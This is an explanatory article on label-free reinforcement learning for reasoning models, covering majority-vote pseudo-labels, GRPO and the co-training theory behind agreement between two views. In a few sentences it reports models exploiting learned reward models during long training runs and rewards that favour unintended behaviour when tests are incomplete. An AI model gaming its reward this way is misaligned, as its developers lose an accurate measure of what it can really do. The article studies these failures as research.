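# How far label-free self-improvement can go when one model supplies both views

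## Label-free training, reasoning models and what counts as a view

Label-free self-improvement is further training of an AI model in which nobody supplies correct answers. The reward comes from the model's own outputs or from those of peer models. Researchers have applied it mostly to reasoning models, large language models that write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Typically the model attempts a problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with a second opinion, which in many systems comes from the same model. Since 1998, theorists have studied a closely related idea called co-training, in which a learner has two separate sources of evidence about each example.

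### Training on problems with known answers

Label-free methods change one part of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an established training technique. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a well-documented case, the training of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

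Each training step took 32 questions, and the model produced 16 outputs for each. One such sampled attempt is a rollout. For a mathematics question, a simple program pulled the final answer out of each rollout and compared it with the stored correct answer. For a programming question, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. Correct rollouts earned a reward, with a further reward for correct formatting. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scored each rollout against the others on the same question:

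$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts and $A_i$ is the rollout's "advantage". The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, the question contributes no training signal.

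The model was not shown how to reason, and training scored only the final answer of each rollout. Over training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs. They say the method needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and they call scaling it up an open challenge for tasks without a dependable reward, such as writing.

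### Why correct answers run out

RLVR scores answers automatically, but somebody still has to provide the answer key. In their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that every new task needs a new answer, test or other criterion. Experts are expensive, and an open-ended task may have several acceptable answers. Near the limit of expert ability, graders may themselves need a model's help to spot errors. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* about models that reach or pass human expertise in specialized domains, where reliable answers become harder to get at any price.

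This argument is about where training is heading, but the experiments mostly use mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers withhold the answers during training and use them only to measure accuracy. They need the answers to tell whether a method works, but as a result most of the evidence comes from problems that are easier to check than the ones that motivate the research.

### One step of majority-vote training

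Without an answer key, training needs a substitute. A pseudo-label is an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, took the pseudo-label from a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 rollouts per question, finds the most common final answer and gives each rollout a majority-vote reward:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer of } y \text{ matches the most common answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

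The rest of the recipe is unchanged, except that the update uses only 32 of the 64 rollouts. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after training on the test questions without their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Suppose a shop cuts a price of $200 by 10% and then raises the new price by 10%. What is the final price? The right answer is $198, since 10% of $180 is only $18. The tempting wrong answer is $200.

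Suppose five of eight rollouts end in 198, two in 200 and one in 180. The pseudo-label is 198, so the five rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, which gives advantages of +0.77 for the five and −1.29 for the three. The update makes 198 more likely, just as it would have with the answer key.

Now take a weaker model with the same spread of answers, but with 200 as the popular one:

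| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Resulting advantage | Answer-key reward | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 198 (right) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 180 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The vote is as decisive as before, and the rewards don't distinguish the two cases, but this time the update lowers the probability of the two correct rollouts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this error can reinforce itself, with the popular wrong answer gaining vote share from round to round. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the correct answer is often not the most frequent one, particularly on complex tasks, sometimes because the model has a systematic bias.

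The table makes a wrong vote look more harmful than it usually is, because a training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the sum to one shared set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of 256 problems for one model, 76 had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76, to a first approximation. Wrong labels do damage when they push the weights in a common direction, as a widely held misconception would, but they largely cancel if each is wrong in a different way.

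Wilson and colleagues present this as a criterion, not a guarantee, and the general question remains open. A month later, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that the lack of a formal framework for when self-generated pseudo-labels are reliable was still an obstacle to designing such methods.

### Intrinsic rewards and external checks

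The majority vote is an intrinsic reward, which depends only on the model's own outputs or confidence. He et al. divide these rewards into those that measure agreement among rollouts, as the vote does, and those that measure certainty within a single rollout. "Self-certainty", for example, is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next words at each point in the text, whatever those words are. Both groups rest on the assumption that consistency or confidence correlates with correctness.

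An external check is a test whose result does not depend on the model's judgement, such as running a program against a set of tests or submitting a formal proof to Lean, a proof-checking program. Such checks are attractive because verifying a solution is often much easier than finding one. For example, it can be very hard to find the integral of a function, but a computer can test a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at a few points. Also, as He and colleagues observe, a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves.

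Yang and colleagues warn that even external rewards, such as those from tests, can favour unintended behaviour when the tests are incomplete. Researchers also classify borderline cases differently. In DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, a language model grades written proofs. Yang and colleagues put it with evaluators that apply human-provided criteria, while He and colleagues list it among external rewards. By the definition used here, it is not an external check, because a model judges the proofs.

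### Two views of a web page

The idea of a "view" comes from a simpler problem. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to identify certain kinds of university web page, such as faculty home pages. Labelling pages by hand was slow, but millions of unlabelled pages were available.

Each page came with two kinds of evidence: the text on the page and the text of the links pointing to it. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, as does "my advisor" in a link. Each kind of evidence is a view, meaning one of two or more sources of evidence about the same answer. The program could collect pages that "my advisor" links pointed to, treat them as probable faculty pages and use them to train a classifier that read only page text. That classifier's predictions could then supply training examples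 for a classifier that read only link text. The labels each classifier supplied for the other are now called pseudo-labels.

Blum and Mitchell required each view to be sufficient, meaning that it could determine the right label by itself, given enough training. They also required the views to be independent given the label. For example, once we know that a page belongs to a faculty member, the words on the page should give no further information about the words in the links. This seemed somewhat plausible because different people write the page and the links. But Blum and Mitchell proved that, with such views, a weak predictor can become accurate without more labels, and they conceded that this theorem made the independence assumption look less realistic.

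They also described the opposite extreme, in which the two views are always identical. Unlabelled examples may then not help, because the classifiers for the two views can make the same mistakes.

### Where a second view of a reasoning problem could come from

A mathematics problem usually arrives as a single piece of text, and no stranger has written a link to it. Researchers therefore have to manufacture a second view or borrow one. The main candidates are these:

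- Another rollout. This is what majority voting uses. Random sampling makes the rollouts differ, but they share a prompt and a set of weights, so a misconception in the weights can turn up in most of them at once.
- A rephrased question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, reworded each problem while keeping its mathematical content. The majority answer to the reworded version became the pseudo-label for the original, and the other way round. They acknowledge that the current model still produces both sets of pseudo-labels, and that the result may depend on how good the rewording is.
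- An older copy. In another version of the method, Zhang and colleagues took pseudo-labels from a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights. The average follows the model quickly at first and more slowly later. A new mistake therefore takes time to reach the reward.
- The model as judge. *CoVerRL* (2026) gives one model two roles. As solver it generates answers and a majority vote drafts a pseudo-label; as verifier it filters out drafts that look wrong. Training updates both roles together, in the hope that a better verifier yields cleaner pseudo-labels and these in turn a better solver.
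- Another model. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained models that share no weights and rewarded each for matching the majority answer of another. Before training, models from different families overlapped less in their errors than models from the same family. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) likewise draws its reward from an outside model in a different family, on the grounds that a self-generated reward reinforces any error that many rollouts share.
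- A program. In the system of Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, the rollouts vote on a candidate answer, but rollouts that match it receive the reward for agreement only if Lean verifies the answer. If the check is inconclusive, the method discards the candidate and falls back on a different reward.

A derived view is a second view that comes from the model being trained, such as an extra rollout, an answer to a rephrased question, the output of an older copy, or the model's own judgment of an answer. Derived views are easy to produce, need no second model from another developer, and work on problems that no program can check. However, they may not differ enough from the first view to be useful.

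### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two views each give the right answer on 70% of problems, and each spreads its mistakes evenly over the same ten wrong answers. If the views are independent given the right answer, they agree on the right answer in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 0.9%, so an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If one view duplicates the other, they always agree, and the shared answer is right 70% of the time, the same as for one view alone. With a derived view, the accuracy of agreed answers might fall anywhere between these figures. It could also fall below 70% if the second view is more likely to match the first when the first is wrong than when it is right.

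Agreement that is good evidence of accuracy at step 10 of training may be poor evidence by step 1,000. Every update rewards agreement, so agreement tends to rise whether or not accuracy does, and with a derived view the same update eventually changes both views. Researchers fear collapse, in which the self-computed reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls.

When both views come from the same weights, how strong is their agreement as evidence of the truth, and how long into training does it stay that strong?

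## Why two independent views can teach each other without labels

Agreement between two views is strongest as evidence when the views are independent given the label, as Blum and Mitchell assumed for the text of a web page and the text of the links pointing to it. In this ideal case, a model can learn a surprising amount from unlabeled examples, but it still needs a little outside information about the correct labels.

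### How one label spreads through unlabeled examples

Blum and Mitchell wrote each example as a pair $(x_1, x_2)$, with one part for each view. Since both views are sufficient, some rule $f_1$ gives the right label from $x_1$ alone and another rule $f_2$ gives it from $x_2$ alone. These two rules therefore never disagree on an example that can occur, and Blum and Mitchell call such a pair of rules "compatible" with the data. A learner can test compatibility without labels by checking whether two candidate rules give the same answer on each page, and it can discard pairs that don't.

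They pictured the data as a bipartite graph, which has two sides and lines only between them. Each possible $x_1$ is a dot on the left, each possible $x_2$ is a dot on the right, and a line joins two dots if an example with that combination can occur. Compatible rules must give the same label to both ends of every line, so all the dots in a connected component (a set of dots that can reach one another along the lines) must share a label.

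Blum and Mitchell reinterpret an earlier method by Yarowsky in these terms. The task is to decide whether the word "plant" means a factory or a living thing. One view is the document in which the word occurs, and the other is the wording around it. Yarowsky had observed that a word like "plant" very probably keeps one meaning throughout a document. Suppose one document contains "plant workers" and "plant closure", and another contains "plant closure" and "plant manager". The shared phrase connects the two documents, so labelling any one of the four occurrences in effect labels them all.

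A second view can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose each view has $N$ possible values, half of them positive, and all legal combinations are equally likely. A learner that sees one view and can only memorize needs a number of labels proportional to $N$. With both views, on the order of $N \log N$ unlabeled examples are enough to merge the graph into two components, one positive and one negative. One label in each component is then enough to classify every example.

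Memorizing works only if the same values recur. Most web pages have their own text, so a useful learner has to generalize to pages it has never seen. Blum and Mitchell's main theorem covers this harder case.

### From a weak predictor to an accurate one

The theorem starts from a "weakly useful predictor", a rule $h$ that reads only the first view and is slightly informative. Writing $f$ for the correct label (1 for yes, 0 for no), the rule must satisfy two conditions for some $\epsilon$ that is not vanishingly small:

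$$\Pr[h=1] \ge \epsilon, \qquad \Pr[f=1 \mid h=1] \ge \Pr[f=1] + \epsilon$$

The rule has to output yes reasonably often, and when it does, the correct answer has to be noticeably more likely to be yes than it is overall. Blum and Mitchell give the example of a rule that classifies a web page as a university course's home page if it contains the word "handouts".

Suppose the views are independent given the label, and the correct rule for the second view belongs to a class that some algorithm can learn despite random errors in its training labels. Then a learner can start from any weakly useful predictor and reach any desired accuracy using only unlabeled examples.

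The proof treats the weak rule's answers as noisy labels for the other view. An example with invented numbers shows why these labels are good enough despite their errors. Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and 60% of the pages with that word are course pages. A rule that flags every page containing "handouts" then misses 73% of course pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. We use these labels to train a second classifier that reads only the links.

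The labels are poor, but independence means that course pages have the same mix of link words whether or not the rule flagged them, and the same is true of other pages. Suppose the word "course" occurs in the links to 50% of course pages and 5% of other pages. It then occurs in the links to 32% of flagged pages, 60% of which are course pages, and 13% of unflagged pages, about 18% of which are course pages. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 19. The gap for every other link word shrinks by the same factor, about 0.42, and none changes direction. Measuring a smaller gap takes more pages, but unlabeled pages are easy to collect.

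Without independence, one classifier can learn the other's mistakes. If most of the wrongly flagged pages were seminar pages, and the links to those pages usually contained the word "seminar", the link classifier would learn "seminar" as a sign of a course page. Training on more unlabeled pages would reinforce this error.

### How much noise is too much

Blum and Mitchell's proof needs a precise condition on the noise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positive examples that the weak rule labels negative, and $\beta$ the share of negative examples that it labels positive. If $p$ is the share of positive examples overall, $c$ is the share that the rule flags, and $q$ is the share of flagged examples that really are positive, then

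$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

For a weakly useful predictor, $c$ and $q-p$ are both positive, so the sum is below 1. In the example it is about 0.78.

Standard noise-tolerant algorithms are designed for data where both kinds of mistake are equally common, but here the rates differ. Blum and Mitchell add noise to make them equal. In the example, the learner would flip 40% of the negative labels to positive at random, so that every page, course page or not, has a 43% chance of carrying the wrong label. These algorithms can handle any rate below 50%, and the equalized rate is below 50% exactly when $\alpha + \beta < 1$. The weak rule can therefore miss most of the course pages and still be usable.

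Even with independent views, some learning methods can fail. In an extended version of the paper, Blum and Mitchell consider pseudo-labels that mark two thirds of the positive examples as negative and are otherwise correct. A rule that labels every example negative makes half as many errors against these pseudo-labels as the correct rule does. A learner that minimizes its errors on them could therefore choose that useless rule. Blum and Mitchell avoid this by giving the examples labelled positive and the examples labelled negative equal total weight.

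The extended version also relaxes the assumption that the two correct rules always agree. If independence holds, occasional disagreement just adds noise. For example, suppose that yes and no are equally common and that the best rules for the two views disagree on 10% of examples, half in each direction. By the paper's formula, the useful signal $1-\alpha-\beta$ then shrinks by a fifth. A 2009 blog post, *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training*, goes further and argues that the views need not be sufficient if they are independent and the learner combines the two classifiers at the end, so independence seems to be the most important condition.

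The same threshold appears in reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO training with a grader that rejects some correct solutions and accepts some incorrect ones. In their model, the share of incorrect solutions falls if the two error rates sum to less than 1 and rises if they sum to more. Below the threshold, noise slows learning but does not lower the final accuracy, provided the model sometimes finds a correct solution initially. They then trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, its accuracy on held-out problems rose below the threshold and fell above it.

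A majority vote does not produce this kind of noise. In the earlier example, where five of eight rollouts gave the wrong price of $200, the vote rejected both correct rollouts and rewarded five of the six incorrect ones, so the two error rates on that problem were 1 and 0.83, far over the limit. When the vote is right, both rates are zero. Averaging over all problems hides this difference, and the problems with wrong votes may have a lot in common. Rad and colleagues warn that supervision from AI models can contain systematic biases, not just random errors, and that error rates may drift as the model and its grader change together.

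### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to pick out course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. In each of five runs, they set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the learner 12 labeled pages, 3 positive and 9 negative. The rest served as unlabeled data.

They trained one classifier on the words of the page and another on the words of the links. Both used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate clue. In each round, each classifier picked four pages from a random pool of about 75 unlabeled ones: the page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. These pages joined the training set with the labels the classifiers had given them, and both classifiers were retrained on the larger set before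 the next round. After 30 rounds, the training set had grown by as many as 240 pages, all labeled by the classifiers.

| Test error | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A rule that always answered no would have had an error rate of 22%. Co-training cut the error of the page classifier and the combined classifier by about half, but hardly improved the link classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to support an accurate rule. If so, link text is a poor example of a sufficient view, though it was still good enough to help train the page classifier.

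The test used only one data set and one target, and Blum and Mitchell called the results preliminary. The learner also had some help beyond its 12 labels, because picking one positive page for every three negative ones roughly matched the true proportions in the data. The extended version notes that performance was sensitive to this ratio.

The experiment also differs from the procedure in the theorem's proof. The proof passes labels from one view to the other and relies on a noise-tolerant learner, while the experiment went back and forth for 30 rounds and kept only confident predictions. Wang and Zhou (2017) note in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that choosing confident examples is not guaranteed to work better than choosing random ones, because the confidence may be unreliable. They also note that the original algorithm trains each classifier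 partly on its own labels. Many later versions use only the other classifier's labels, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

A follow-up, *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000), gives some evidence that the two views themselves matter. When the features split naturally into two independent sets, algorithms that used the split did better than algorithms that ignored it. An artificial split could still help when no natural one existed.

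### How disagreement limits error

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that learning is possible, but it gives a learner no way to tell how well it has done. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) proved a bound on error that depends on how often two rules disagree, which can be measured on unlabeled data.

Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $h_1$ be the output of a rule that reads only the first view, $h_2$ the output of a rule that reads only the second, and $y$ the true label. If the views are independent given $y$, then

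$$I(h_1; h_2) \le I(h_1; y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The views have nothing in common except the label, so any information one output gives about the other must come through the label. If the outputs of two rules carry a lot of information about each other, they must also carry a lot of information about the label.

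For yes/no questions there is a simple version. Suppose the rules have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1) = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1)$$

If $e_1$ is at most one half, the last term cannot be negative, so $d$ is at least $e_1$. The same holds for $e_2$. So if two rules do no worse than chance and disagree on 5% of examples, each is wrong on at most 5%.

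The full theorem allows any number of labels and lets a rule abstain when it has no opinion. Take the examples on which $h_2$ outputs label $i$ and $h_1$ does not abstain, and let $d_i$ be the share on which $h_1$ outputs something else. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{error of } h_1 \text{ on label } i \;\le\; \frac{d_i + s_i}{1 - 2d_i - 2s_i}$$

as long as the denominator is positive for every label. The term $s_i$ allows for sampling error. It grows with the complexity of the rules and shrinks as the number of relevant unlabeled examples increases. With a very large sample, 5% disagreement gives a bound of 5.6%, which is close to the simple version. At 32% disagreement the bound is 89% and practically worthless. So this is a guarantee for rules that already agree most of the time.

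The bound holds for all pairs of rules at once, so a learner with enough unlabeled data can search through a huge number of pairs, pick the one that agrees best and still trust the result. This comes close to justifying a reward for agreement. But it works because the two rules use different evidence, and training on page text can't change what strangers wrote in their links. When one model produces both answers, training can make the answers more alike without making either better.

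High agreement alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when the views are independent. Two rules that always answer yes agree every time, yet on balanced questions each is wrong half the time. The simple version of the bound doesn't rule them out, because both are wrong whenever the answer is no. Their outputs also share no information, because they are constant. The full theorem excludes them by requiring good agreement on every label separately, which is impossible for a pair that never answers no.

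Dasgupta and colleagues also give a reason for letting rules abstain. A procedure that labels every example can end up with wrong guesses and wrong rules that support each other. Abstaining when the evidence is weak might avoid this, and their theorem gives better guarantees for a rule that abstains than for one that guesses. They concede that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

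### Why unlabeled data can't tell yes from no

If two rules agree on nearly every example, they will agree just as often after we swap yes and no in the output of both. Unlabeled data therefore cannot distinguish an excellent pair of rules from a pair that is almost always wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that their method finds the right answer up to a permutation of the labels, and that unlabeled data alone cannot do better. There are 2 permutations of two labels and 120 of five, and a small amount of labeled data can pick out the right one.

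The graph gives the same result. With yes/no labels and independent views, every positive $x_1$ can occur with every positive $x_2$, and likewise for the negatives, so the graph has two components. Each component can be labeled yes or no, which leaves the four compatible answers that Blum and Mitchell list: the truth, its exact opposite, all yes and all no. The weakly useful predictor provides the slight bias needed to choose the truth.

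This also explains why they came to doubt their assumption that the two views are independent. It implies that unlabeled data narrows an enormous set of possible rules down to four, which is a lot to expect of real web pages.

Making the choice takes very little labeled data. *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, by Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, cites a result by Balcan and Blum that, under independence, a single labeled example is enough if there are sufficiently many unlabeled ones. To find how much of this saving comes from the independence assumption itself, the paper works out how many labels a learner would need with the two views but no unlabeled data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure the complexity of the two classes of rules. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows like $\sqrt{d_1 d_2/\varepsilon}$, compared with $d/\varepsilon$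 for ordinary learning with a single class of complexity $d$. With a complexity of 100 throughout and an acceptable error of 1%, that is roughly 1,000 labels instead of 10,000, and enough unlabeled data reduces the 1,000 to one.

In reasoning models, a consistent misconception has the same effect as a swapped label. A solver that assumes the 10% cut and the 10% rise cancel will give the original price on every version of the earlier price problem, so each right answer has a matching wrong one, such as 200 for 198 or 100 for 99. Two views that share this misconception agree as reliably on these problems as two views that do the arithmetic correctly, and more unlabeled problems of the same kind will not reveal the error. Label-free training has no labeled examples to show which answers are right, so the initial bias toward the truth has to come from what the model learned earlier.

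### Recovering the error rate from agreement alone

Under independence, agreement can do more than limit the error rate. Sometimes it determines the error rate exactly. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), start from an identity that holds for any two yes/no predictors:

$$a = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}$$

Here $a$ is how often the predictors agree and $e_{12}$ is how often both are wrong. If their errors are independent, $e_{12}$ is simply $e_1 e_2$. If they also have the same error rate $e$, the identity becomes

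$$(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1$$

Suppose two such predictors answer a balanced set of yes/no questions, and each is 80% accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. We can recover their error rate $e$ from the agreement rate $a$ alone, without checking any answers. Here $2a-1$ is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and solving $1-2e = 0.6$ gives an error rate of 20%.

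The square root could also be −0.6, which gives an error rate of 80%. This is the relabeling problem again, because two predictors that are each wrong 80% of the time also agree on 68% of questions. Platanios and colleagues rule out the second solution by assuming that every predictor does better than chance.

The calculation also assumed equal error rates. Without that, one agreement rate can't determine two unknowns. Predictors with error rates of 10% and 27.5% would also agree 68% of the time. A third independent predictor solves this problem, because three predictors give three agreement rates:

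$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

For example, if the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the error rates come out at 10%, 20% and 30%.

Platanios and colleagues tried this on classifiers from NELL, a system that learns from web text which categories noun phrases belong to, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. One classifier used the adjectives that occur with a phrase, another the verbs, and a third the other words and phrases around it. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values below 0 or above 50%. A more flexible method used four classifiers and chose the estimates that made their errors as independent as the observed agreement allowed. Those estimates were off by 0.5 points.

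NELL's developers had tried to make its classifiers err independently, but the independence assumption still failed. A measure of dependence that would be zero for independent errors was about 8.2. When errors coincide more often than chance, especially when predictors copy each other's answers, the predictors agree more and look more accurate than they are.

### When the two views are identical

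Blum and Mitchell also described the opposite extreme, where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$. Each view can still be sufficient, and the correct rules still agree on every example. But each dot on the left of the graph now connects only to the matching dot on the right. Every component is a single line, so a label cannot spread from one example to another.

The noise argument also fails if the second classifier can see the word that produced the labels. Suppose we use the rule that labels a page by whether it contains "handouts" to train a second classifier that reads the same page text instead of the links. The 73% of course pages that the rule missed are exactly the ones without "handouts", so the errors are no longer random given the text the second classifier reads. With enough unlabeled pages, it learns to label a page as a course page exactly when it contains "handouts", and it reproduces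 every mistake. The two classifiers then agree on every page, and Wang and Zhou note that co-training without disagreement degenerates into self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions.

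## How much dependence co-training survives, and why it stops improving

Most real pairs of views fall between independent and identical. After 1998, theorists found that co-training can work with much more dependence than Blum and Mitchell assumed, but the learners must then meet stricter requirements. Progress can also stop early if errors spread from one view to the other, the learners become too similar, or the views contain too little information.

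### Weak dependence

In 2002, Steven Abney showed that co-training can succeed with views that are only partly independent. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning*, describe this condition, called weak dependence, as a mixture. Once the label is fixed, the two views are independent with probability $\lambda$, and with probability $1-\lambda$ they can be related in any way at all. In symbols,

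$$\Pr[x_1, x_2 \mid y] \ge \lambda \, \Pr[x_1 \mid y]\,\Pr[x_2 \mid y]$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, this is independence given the label. If $\lambda$ is 0, it is no restriction.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and we have a small set of pages known to be course pages. We train a link classifier that recognizes 99% of them and never flags a page of another kind. Under weak dependence, the share of these training pages that the classifier misses is at least a tenth of the share it misses among all course pages. Since it misses only 1% of the training pages, it can miss at most 10% of all course pages. A single round of teaching can therefore be enough, as it is with independent views.

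Agreement also remains evidence of accuracy, though weaker. Diakonikolas and colleagues use an earlier result showing that if two rules disagree on less than a share $\epsilon$ of examples, the pair must be within $4\epsilon/\lambda$ of one of the four answers that independence also leaves open (the truth, its opposite, all yes or all no). With 1% disagreement, the margin is 8% if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a nearly useless 40% if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

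Blum and Mitchell's method of learning from a weak rule's noisy labels no longer works after this change, because the rule's mistakes may now follow a pattern in the other view, as with the seminar pages. Diakonikolas and colleagues address this by asking for the true labels of some examples, mainly those on which the two learners disagree. Their method therefore still needs some labels, but the number does not grow as the target error shrinks, at least for rules that a learner can acquire with a limited number of mistakes.

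### Expansion

Under weak dependence, any two values that are possible for a given label must sometimes occur together. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang dropped this requirement and assumed only that, whatever positive examples the learners already recognize, one learner always recognizes some that the other doesn't.

Let $S_1$ be the set of values that the first learner is sure are positive, and $S_2$ the same for the second learner. The positive examples are $\epsilon$-expanding if, for every possible choice of $S_1$ and $S_2$,

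$$\Pr[\text{exactly one is sure}] \ge \epsilon \cdot \min\big(\Pr[\text{both are sure}],\ \Pr[\text{neither is sure}]\big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, both learners are sure about 20% of the positive examples, and both are unsure about at least another 20%, then there must be at least 2% about which only one is sure. One learner can teach the other on those examples, and without any, co-training gets stuck. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary because it also covers pairs of sets that would never come up in training.

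Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with data that fall into clusters. Each cluster in the first view occurs with only three clusters in the second, and each learner treats everything in a cluster as having the same label. Most pairs of clusters never occur together, which violates weak dependence, but labels can still spread. One labelled example gives a label to its cluster in the first view, and that label passes to three clusters in the second. If each of those has two other partners, the first view now has seven labelled clusters, then the second has 15 and the first 31. Overlaps slow this down, but if the links are random, the graph of links between clusters will very probably expand.

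The two views can even be nearly identical. In another of their examples, each view is a list of $d$ numbers, and an example is positive if every number falls within a certain range. The second view repeats the first, except that one randomly chosen number gets a new value within its range. With $d = 20$, the views share 19 of their 20 numbers, yet the data expand, with $\epsilon$ on the order of $1/d$.

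Their theorem is about the following procedure. In each round, we collect the unlabelled examples that at least one learner is sure are positive. We retrain both learners on them as positive examples and repeat. If the learners start out sure about a share $\rho$ of the data, an error rate of $\epsilon_{\text{fin}}$ takes a number of rounds

$$N = O\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\text{fin}}} + \frac{1}{\epsilon\,\rho}\right)$$

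Early on, the share of positive examples on which both classifiers are confident grows by a factor of at least $1+\epsilon/2$ per round. Later, the remaining share roughly halves every $8/\epsilon$ rounds. Views that are near-copies therefore slow co-training but don't lower its final accuracy. This also explains why co-training in practice alternates between the views many times, which the earlier theorems did not require.

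### The price is that learners can't be confident and wrong

The theorem assumes that a learner is right whenever it is sure an example is positive. A learner can meet this requirement if it can learn from positive examples alone without ever accepting a negative one. For the number ranges above, it could accept only values between the smallest and largest positive examples it has seen, though it would miss some positive examples at first. Each learner must also end up missing very few. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a target error of 1%, it may miss only about one in 8,000 of the positive examples it trains on.

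Co-training can work even when pseudo-labels are wrong very often, provided the views are independent. If it relies on expansion instead, the views can be nearly the same, but the pseudo-labels must be right. Derived views meet neither condition, because they are closely related and a language model is often confident and wrong.

*A New Analysis of Co-Training* (Wang and Zhou, 2010) identifies the conditions necessary for co-training to succeed. It treats each view as a graph that links examples likely to share a label. If the links are never wrong, co-training succeeds exactly when a chain of links, from either view, connects every unlabelled example to a labelled one. This condition is weaker than expansion. If some links are wrong, the correct evidence about each example must also outweigh the incorrect evidence whenever labels reach a new group of examples. Checking this requires the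 true labels.

### Altered copies of one input

The closest theoretical match to a derived view comes from image recognition, where researchers often train a classifier to give the same answer for a picture and a slightly altered copy. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) analysed this practice in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, using a version of expansion. They call two inputs neighbours if some alteration of one is identical or very close to some alteration of the other. They note that an input and a random neighbour could serve as the two views in co-training, although such views are "highly correlated".

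The analysis relies on two assumptions. The first is expansion within each class, which means that any small set $V$ of inputs in a class, together with its neighbours, is at least $c$ times as large as $V$, for some $c$ above 1. The second is separation, which means that inputs from different classes are rarely neighbours.

Training starts with a classifier that assigns pseudo-labels to the data. A new classifier then has to match those labels while also giving neighbours the same answer. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work gives the main result informally. If the original classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the best solution to the new training problem satisfies

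$$\text{new error} \le \frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{old error}$$

With $c = 5$, an error rate of 10% falls to at most 5%. The bound guarantees an improvement only if $c$ is above 3.

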